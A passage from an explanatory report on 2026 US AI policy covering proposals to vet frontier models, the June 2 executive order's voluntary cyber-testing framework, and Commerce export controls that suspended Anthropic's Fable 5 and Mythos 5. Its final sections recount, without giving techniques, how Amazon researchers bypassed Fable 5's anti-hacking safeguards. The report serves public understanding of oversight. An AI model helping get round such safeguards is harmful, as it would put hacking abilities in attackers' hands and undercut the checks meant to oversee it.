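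The Pentagon remained hostile to Anthropic in the spring, even as the company's relations with the White House improved. On April 30, Hegseth told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. Trump was friendlier and told CNBC that the company was "shaping up".

### A proposal to vet models

On May 4, the New York Times reported that Trump was considering government oversight of new AI models. *White House Considers Vetting AI Models* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the report's main passage. Officials were discussing an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and government officials to examine possible oversight procedures. According to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026), one proposal was a government review of new models, and White House officials had already told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the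 plans. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and the White House dismissed talk of an order as speculation.

Officials had not settled what a review would involve. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* cites a Times report that some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block their release. On May 5, Politico described a tougher version, in which companies might have to go through the government before releasing a model. Companies would keep control of their products under the first version but would need permission to sell them under the second.

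Meanwhile, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, was working on a narrower plan. It would require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*. The plan would not affect public releases.

Hassett went further than any other official. On May 6, he told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which models that could create vulnerabilities would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the rest of his answer, in which he said "Mythos is the first" and that he and his colleagues were working on the problem "almost full-time".

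Hassett's comparison alarmed the industry because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a company sell a drug, and testing one takes years. Congress gave the FDA that power by law, but no equivalent law covers AI models, so an executive order alone probably could not have created an "FDA for AI". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, told Politico that the effect on competition could be "huge" if one company got approval while its rival had to wait for weeks or months (*White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*, 2026).

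The White House retreated the same evening. Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and would rely on "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy". A day later, an unnamed senior official told Politico that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted "partnership", not "government regulation". Hassett's full answer doesn't support the complaint about context, although he did say the order was only a possibility. He later told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

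The softer statements did not rule out early access. White House staff were also discussing whether the intelligence agencies should assess models before wide release. One official told Politico that part of the aim was to let those agencies study and exploit new tools before Russia and China learned what the tools could do, which would make the review useful for American spying as well as public safety.

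By May 13, the effort had stalled. Officials disagreed over whether testing belonged in the Commerce Department or with the national security agencies, and Trump was about to leave for a summit in Beijing. On May 21, he called off the signing of an executive order, which remained unsigned at the end of the month.

### The testing agreements

On May 5, the Commerce Department's CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, described the tests in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, some of the work can take place in classified settings, and CAISI can continue its tests after release.

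The new agreements extended a program that began in August 2024, when CAISI, under its Biden-era name, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as MeriTalk pointed out. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, more than it could plausibly have done in the four weeks since Anthropic's announcement. It also said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the 2025 action plan. The timing still made the new agreements look like a response to Mythos, and the alarm may have sped them up.

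The announcement did not give CAISI the power to stop a release, and the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) confirmed that officials were not blocking any. The agreements were therefore consistent with the March framework, which had called for agencies able to understand frontier models and for consultation with their developers.

CAISI was in some disarray at the time. In April, the administration had dismissed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after days in the job and replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. According to Goldman, Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the center, and a conservative think tank, the America First Policy Institute, considered the center underfunded. Days after CAISI publicized the new agreements, its staff were told, without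 explanation, to take the web page down, a source told Axios. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department would say on the record whether the program was continuing.

### Was it a reversal?

Many observers thought the administration had reversed its position on AI regulation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the plans "a 180" for an administration that had opposed "any sort of regulation". Tina Nguyen of The Verge used the same phrase, according to The Week's opinion round-up *AI*. A former Trump White House official complained to The Hill (2026) about "flip-flopping" and said there was "no clear direction or leader".

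Mandatory approval before release would have contradicted the March framework, since waiting for permission is the kind of burden the White House wanted to spare companies, but voluntary testing was compatible with it. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* pointed to the framework's one recommendation on frontier models and asked whether it would ever lead to delayed releases. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, told GZERO that a federal mandate to limit releases seemed unlikely. By the end of May, the administration's formal policy had hardly changed, although its tone had changed a great deal.

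Newton was among the warmest in welcoming the change. He thought officials should have taken the dangers seriously from the start, but wrote that he would "settle for the administration taking them seriously now". (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Representative Josh Gottheimer, a critic of the March framework, wanted the White House to set up a testing process by executive action while Congress worked on a law. In the New York Times, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, called for independent bodies to audit developers' safety claims under government oversight. These audits would be compulsory, which goes well beyond anything CAISI had arranged.

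Several people who favored oversight distrusted this version of it. Chowdhury feared that evaluations would become "another political tool", and Newton thought officials might hold back models whose answers they considered "woke". Others worried about the companies' influence. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg objected that technology executives on the proposed working group would "write the rules meant to police them". Both concerns arose because the proposals did not say who would decide whether a model was safe or by what standard.

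Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the opponents' fullest case in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner commentary published on May 29. He wrote that the administration "had it right the first time" and was now making "a textbook overcorrection". Londono argued that nobody in government thirty years ago foresaw online shopping on today's scale, and that strict early rules for the internet might have prevented it. He also thought voluntary guidelines and CAISI's agreements already gave the government what it needed. He expected that if officials tightened the rules after this model, they would impose harsher ones after the next.

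Londono was right that an official who proposes drug-style approval one day and disowns it within a week does not have a settled policy. But the voluntary testing he preferred works as an early warning only while every leading developer takes part, and he did not explain what should happen if one refused. The internet is also not a close parallel, because the early internet's critics were guessing about future harms, while the worry in April was about a specific and demonstrated ability to attack software. Opinion within Cato was divided. Kevin Frazier, an AI fellow there, told GZERO Media that checking whether companies follow their own safety procedures had become "a core part of a legislative framework", especially after Mythos.

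### How much did Mythos itself cause?

Mythos probably explains when the debate changed and why it was mostly about hacking. The bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement, the email about access followed a week later, and officials named the model when they explained themselves. Hassett said "Mythos is the first", and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on May 7 that "the Mythos moment is really a cyber moment". These statements carry some weight because they were inconvenient to make. Michael had written the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, and the White House had spent a year dismissing warnings like the company's.

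In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI, was receptive when Bessent told her what Mythos might do to the financial sector, and that this helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Bessent also thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) traced that clash to the early response to Mythos.

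But some of the work had begun before Mythos came out. One of Axios's two sources on the cyber director's plan for Pentagon testing said it was already in progress by then. An official quoted by The Daily Beast said staff had been working "for months" on the order that Trump put off in May, so that work would have begun in March or earlier. Both claims come from anonymous officials who may have wanted the administration to look prepared, but they are plausible, because the action plan had warned about AI and cyberattacks in July 2025. If they are accurate, Mythos sped up existing work and widened it. The cyber director's plan covered models that governments use, and by early May officials were discussing every powerful new model.

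The first reactions were about Mythos, but once OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview, officials could no longer treat the problem as one company's unusual product. GPT-5.5's performance also suggests that the debate would have come soon without Anthropic, although perhaps more quietly. Anthropic's public explanation of why it was withholding Mythos Preview may have alarmed Washington as much as the test results did.

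Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the timing. GZERO Media cited polls in which only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, and reported growing anger about data centers and fear for jobs. With midterm elections due in November, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official, thought a refusal to regulate AI at all would soon be "politically untenable". *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that much of Trump's base favored regulation. These pressures gave politicians a reason to act, but voters had not suddenly changed their minds in April. The March framework had already offered voters something on children and electricity bills, and neither subject leads naturally to testing models for hacking skills.

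The effect of Mythos is harder to separate from the departure of David Sacks, the AI adviser who had helped write the framework, because the two came so close together. Sacks announced his departure on March 26 (Bose, Reuters), 12 days before Anthropic's announcement and the same day Fortune revealed that the model existed. Nguyen wrote that he was pushed out. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) also reported the official explanation, that he had reached the limit of 130 working days a year for a special government employee.

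Wiles and Bessent took over much of Sacks's role, and Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over* (2026) described them as more hands-on and concerned with security. If Sacks had still been running AI policy day to day, the idea of a formal review might not have reached the press. But he became co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers and said he would keep promoting the framework. In May, he argued on Fox Business that the "real issue" was Chinese models, which he expected to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, and that the country should use that time to strengthen its defenses. That month he also reportedly persuaded Trump to shelve the order.

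## What does the June 2 order ask of AI developers?

The White House had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office on May 21 to watch President Trump sign the order. It called the event off about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some of Nextgov's sources said instead that several chief executives could not attend. That can't be the whole explanation, because Trump signed a revised text twelve days later without a ceremony.

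Every detailed account of the lobbying includes David Sacks. Kahn reported that Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and indicated he would not oppose it. Sacks then told Trump that voluntary vetting would amount to de facto licensing, meaning developers would need the government's consent in practice though no law required it. He also feared that a later administration would make it mandatory.

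Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before he announced the postponement. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk replied that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call. The news site Semafor described a wider industry effort that went through officials at the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff.

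The industry was divided, however. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had prompted much of the concern, had indicated that they favored the voluntary system. But that week Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies urged him to have the government test and approve powerful models before release.

### From the May draft to the signed order

Senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put the matter off indefinitely. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross worked to revive the proposal, and officials negotiated through the weekend before a White House meeting on Monday, June 1, which Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved a shorter review that night. On June 2, Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (the "June order").

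Most of the signed order's text matches the May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces in full from a leak. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, identified two notable differences. The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days, which the signed order cut to 30. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST, an agency within Commerce. This strengthened the department's position in its rivalry with the intelligence agencies over testing, but did not put it in charge.

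The length of the review mattered because a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. Tech companies had pushed for 14 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who thought even a 90-day review was worth the delay, cited Neil Chilson's point that developers had recently released six models within three months. Such long reviews could therefore have overlapped, and it was unclear whether CAISI had the staff for them. A 30-day limit reduces the overlap but gives testers less time with each model.

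Sacks gained less from the delay than some coverage implied. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits him with securing the shorter window, a voluntary system and a limit to advanced models. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for language ruling out mandatory licensing. The May draft was already voluntary and limited to advanced models, and it contained the licensing language word for word. Sacks may have won those points in earlier negotiations, though Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) shows that officials had ruled out compulsory approval by May 8. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

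### How Section 3 works

The June order does not directly require AI developers to do anything. Its instructions are for federal agencies, and Section 3 gave them 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary arrangement for early government access to models (the "testing framework"). The lead agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Details of the framework emerged in August and September.

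These agencies must first build a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests of how well AI models can hack. They must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The definition considers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers.

A secret threshold is hard for companies to plan around. Biden's 2023 order used a published amount of computing power, so developers could work out in advance whether a model qualified. Under the June order, developers may not know until they ask, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out. One reasonable argument for secrecy is that publishing detailed tests could show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous. The agencies may share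 their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The NSA director decides where the threshold lies, after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read strictly, the order gives the director only that decision, but lawyers generally took it to include deciding which models cross the threshold. Few agencies know more about hacking than the NSA, but it is also a spy agency that can exploit unpatched flaws in foreign systems, so its interests differ from those of a civilian tester. Ropes & Gray expected that foreign developers in particular might hesitate to give it their models.

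A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners" together. These are organizations that may use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

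In the order, the government's 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports mistakenly put them before public release. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) described a review of up to a month before public release, as did WIRED. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, because a review tied to public release might never have begun. Under the order's wording, the 30 days would have come before Anthropic's partners got the model on April 7.

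The wording also means the public could wait much longer than a month, because partners get early access after the government's review and the order sets no length for the partner stage. The order also doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips that stage and releases a covered model to everyone at once.

The signed order also does not say what officials should do if they find that a model is dangerous. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on May 20 that the draft would postpone that question. Officials could warn the developer, repair government systems or ask for a delay, but Section 3 gives them no power to insist on a delay.

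### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) was meant to reassure companies. It states that nothing in Section 3 should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Licensing would let only approved companies or models operate, and preclearance would require official approval before each release. The clause also covers development and publication, so agencies could not use Section 3 to demand a permit for training a model.

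The clause probably changes little legally, because Trump could hardly have created a binding licensing system by executive order. The clause is more useful as a public commitment and as an instruction to officials designing the testing framework.

The clause applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. An agency with legal power over exports or government contracts, for instance, could still use it against an AI company. Trump or a successor could also replace the order, so the clause does not resolve Sacks's worry about what a future administration might do.

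The order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned clients of the law firm Skadden that these companies might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners themselves.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

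Most of the order is about defending computer systems, and this part responds more directly to what Mythos Preview had shown. Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, working with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that chose to join. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software flaws to avoid duplicate work, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the fixes. It opened in July under the name Gold Eagle.

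These tasks are sensible, given how few of Anthropic's findings open-source maintainers had managed to fix. But the order did little to provide the labor needed to fix the rest. It told the White House budget office to look for grant money for applicants developing AI tools that *detect* flaws, not for people to repair them. It also called for hiring more federal cybersecurity specialists, but they might help government agencies more than they help volunteer maintainers.

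The choice of the Treasury puzzled many people, since CISA and NIST usually handle software vulnerabilities. A tech industry source asked Axios what "substantive expertise" the department had. The Treasury was most likely chosen because Bessent had a leading role in the response to Mythos and because of worry about the banks. Companies also had legal questions to settle before joining. Ropes & Gray noted that a participant's data on flaws might later come out in a lawsuit, and that legal protections for sharing cyber threat information might not cover everything the clearinghouse exchanged.

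Other parts of the order could affect AI developers indirectly. CISA must help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Under Section 4, the Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The section creates no new crimes but specifically mentions AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Ropes & Gray advised companies to check that their agents could not enter systems without authorization.

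### How it compares with the March framework

In March, the White House asked Congress for legislation. The June order instead relied on the President's authority over federal agencies, so the two documents could overlap without either replacing the other. The table compares the recommendations closest to the order's subject.

| March recommendation | June order | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Give security agencies the capacity to understand frontier models (Part II) | Classified tests of hacking ability; more cyber hiring | Fits, and adds an official category of covered models |
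| Plan for security concerns and consult developers (Part II) | Clearinghouse, early access and joint choice of partners | Goes further |
| Strengthen law enforcement against AI-enabled scams (Part II) | Priority for prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Overlaps, but omits scams that involve no hacking |
| Prevent federal coercion over AI content (Part IV) | No provision on content | No direct conflict |
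| Create no new rulemaking body (Part V) | Work assigned to existing agencies | Fits |
| Rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards (Part V) | Secret threshold set by the NSA director | Different approach |
| Preempt burdensome state AI laws (Part VII) | No provision on state laws | Leaves the matter to Congress |

The order has nothing on the framework's other main subjects, such as children's safety, copyright and job training.

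The order is consistent with the framework on the central question of new duties for companies, because it creates no regulator and no compulsory test. Even the early access could be read as a form of the "consultation" with developers that Part II had recommended, although in March the White House had suggested nothing as specific as handing over an unreleased model.

The threshold departs only partly from the framework's preference for industry-led standards. The framework recommended those standards for AI products in particular sectors. Part II also called for security agencies to understand frontier models, which they can hardly do without some way of measuring them.

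The largest addition is the government's role in choosing trusted partners. None of the 27 recommendations gave officials any say in who could use a company's model. The choice affects business as well as security, because a bank or software maker that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before its competitors do. The White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, and the June order offered a more formal way for it to get involved in such decisions but left the criteria undecided.

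### First reactions

The White House tried to keep people from calling the order a reversal. According to O'Brien, it wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and added that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. The statement was accurate, since the order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities, but it left open whether the government was overseeing some models.

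OpenAI and Anthropic each called the order an important step. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also welcomed it, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The comparison with Biden's policies is partly fair. Levi and colleagues saw continuity with the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. But Biden's later order required developers of the largest models to report their test results, which the June order does not.

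Early commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), in Scientific American, described a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order a "notable departure" for a deregulatory administration.

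Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disagreed. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, they argued that accelerationists, who want AI to advance with as few restraints as possible, were still in charge, and that concerns about Mythos had "done very little to change the overall approach of the administration". Their main evidence was that the order made sharing models voluntary and that most major developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so it would mostly extend an existing practice to more agencies. They also took the cut from 90 days to 30 as a sign of the industry's influence.

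Ropes & Gray gave more weight to the institutions the order would create. The firm acknowledged that the order was voluntary and included a clear disclaimer, but warned that its review window, trusted partners and clearinghouse "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Once most leading developers take part, a company that refuses may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. Courts and customers may also come to see participation as part of the care expected of any responsible developer. The firm cited California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which applies only to companies selling to the state but could influence what other buyers expect.

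CSIS more accurately described what companies had to do on June 2, which was nothing new. But in arguing from the CAISI agreements, it overlooks an important difference. Those agreements let officials test a model, while the June order also offered officials a part in deciding who else could use it. Ropes & Gray had little direct evidence for its prediction in early June, but the prediction was plausible because a developer that wants federal contracts has good reasons to accept a government invitation, even when it is free to refuse.

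Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, who had criticized the administration's plans days earlier, called the order "a step in the right direction" because it was voluntary. But he objected to how much it let the NSA director decide which models deserved scrutiny, based on vague criteria. Londono told O'Brien that this was a "dangerous precedent" and that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was still defending in court its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

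## How did export controls take Anthropic's models off the market in June?

On June 12, ten days after President Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order's clause against licensing did not prevent this because it left agencies' export powers intact.

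### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model for general use, and it had protections meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer protections, only to users who already had Mythos Preview.

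The government had seen Fable 5 before the public did. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards. A person close to the company, cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), said officials had also approved the release, though no law required their approval.

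Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. Other technology firms had also discussed the model's security with officials, but several people familiar with the matter considered Jassy's message the most influential, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story.

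At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, June 12, administration officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. They cited a national security concern but did not define it, and Anthropic asked for more information. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a license to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. The letter took effect immediately. Some accounts attach the 90-minute deadline to it, but that deadline had passed before the letter arrived.

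### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The export controls allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online service can usually estimate a user's location and may know which country issued their credit card, but neither reveals citizenship, so a Canadian student in Boston would look much like an American classmate. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and checking passports on that scale would have taken far longer than an evening.

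Many readers were also unsure who counted as foreign. The New York Times reported that the restrictions applied even to people with green cards, who are lawful permanent residents. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explained that the export rules don't count lawful permanent residents as foreign, so the order was probably a little narrower than the Times reported. It still covered people on work or student visas and companies incorporated abroad.

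Mythos 5 had few enough users that Anthropic could have contacted each one. But the organizations using it have foreign employees, and so does Anthropic. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warned that barring foreign employees from a model might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

### The law behind the letter

An export license is government permission to send a sensitive item abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which commodities, software and technology with both civilian and military uses need one. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. These rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

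Companies can normally check published rules to see whether they need a license. With an is-informed letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular item, and the requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The chipmaker Nvidia received some as recently as 2025, according to *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer. Those letters usually concerned specific buyers, whereas Anthropic's covered all foreigners worldwide.

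Anthropic could apply for licenses, so the letter was not formally a ban. But Axios reported that the licenses would have to be individually validated, which is hardly practical for a product with customers in most countries.

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One of them, Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, the department may use interim controls, including by "informing a person that a license is required". That wording suggests Congress had letters like this one in mind. However, the controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out a process with a notice and comment period. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

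On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

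According to BIS, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the agency tell a company that it needs a license when there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military intelligence work. The rule covers military intelligence users from China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few other countries under tight US restrictions. Lutnick wrote that such users might deploy Anthropic's models.

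This authority doesn't depend on first identifying an emerging technology, but it fits the letter's scope badly, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence became the basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Denmark. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Commerce could reply that a spy can open an account from any country, so a narrower rule would be easy to evade.

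### Is using a model an export?

Both authorities apply only if Anthropic was exporting something the rules control. Mayer Brown wrote that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The closest precedent was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy of it. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, saying it would have "stifled American innovation".

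Without the repealed rule, it is hard to say what kind of item a model is under the export regulations. They define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify any such item. The definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traced that wording to at least 1996, long before systems like Fable 5 existed.

Lawyers had even stronger doubts that letting someone use a model is an export. A person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Industry has relied widely on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by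 itself count as releasing it.

The House appeared to share this understanding. In January, it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending on June 30. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that existing law did not cover such use. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because one chamber's vote in 2026 does not settle what a 2018 law means.

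Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority, but lawyers have suggested arguments it could make. One is that access to a model may give away part of the technology, because a developer can collect the model's answers in bulk and use them to train its own, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software, where the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

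Rozenshtein proposed that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for cyberattack tools. This reasoning would make sense for dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, and most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with hacking. The regulations also exempt software that has been widely distributed, which might help Anthropic with Fable 5 but hardly with Mythos 5.

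On June 15, Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". Bloomberg published the letter a day later. The Harvard essay, which quotes from the letter, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's assessment deserves more weight because the letter's wording ruled out some narrower readings that would have been easier to defend.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

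Officials and their allies gave several reasons for the order, which were not fully consistent. In the letter, Lutnick worried about foreign military intelligence. An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and that Anthropic had not agreed to pause. The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. That reason would apply equally to any other company's model with similar hacking skills. A Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal described a wider fear in Washington that adversaries or insiders might steal model weights. This fear might help explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff, but not why it covered people who could only use the models remotely.

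David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, made the most forceful public case on June 13, writing that the flaw gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. "Dario refused," Sacks wrote. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this, telling the New York Times that Anthropic had been happy to discuss the concerns. Anthropic missed the 90-minute deadline while it was still trying to find out what the problem was.

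Anthropic called the response "disproportionate". On June 12, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the bypass had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own less capable Claude Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

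Anthropic also argued that the bypass did not mean its whole system of safeguards had failed. As a safety margin, it had set Fable 5's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, to block many tasks that were probably harmless. The company said the bypass had let through only routine defensive work that fell within this margin. Nobody had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned that if officials recalled a model for every narrow flaw, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

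Anthropic wanted its models back on the market and had just filed confidentially to go public, but people with less at stake supported its claims. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's top model had the same capabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the research, said it did not describe a jailbreak (a bypass of a model's safeguards).

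Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence that no one could have taken the same weakness further, which is a reasonable worry when the underlying model is as capable as Mythos 5. But the government has published no evidence that anyone did. The Cato Institute argued that if the administration considered such restrictions necessary, it should also restrict comparable models from other companies.

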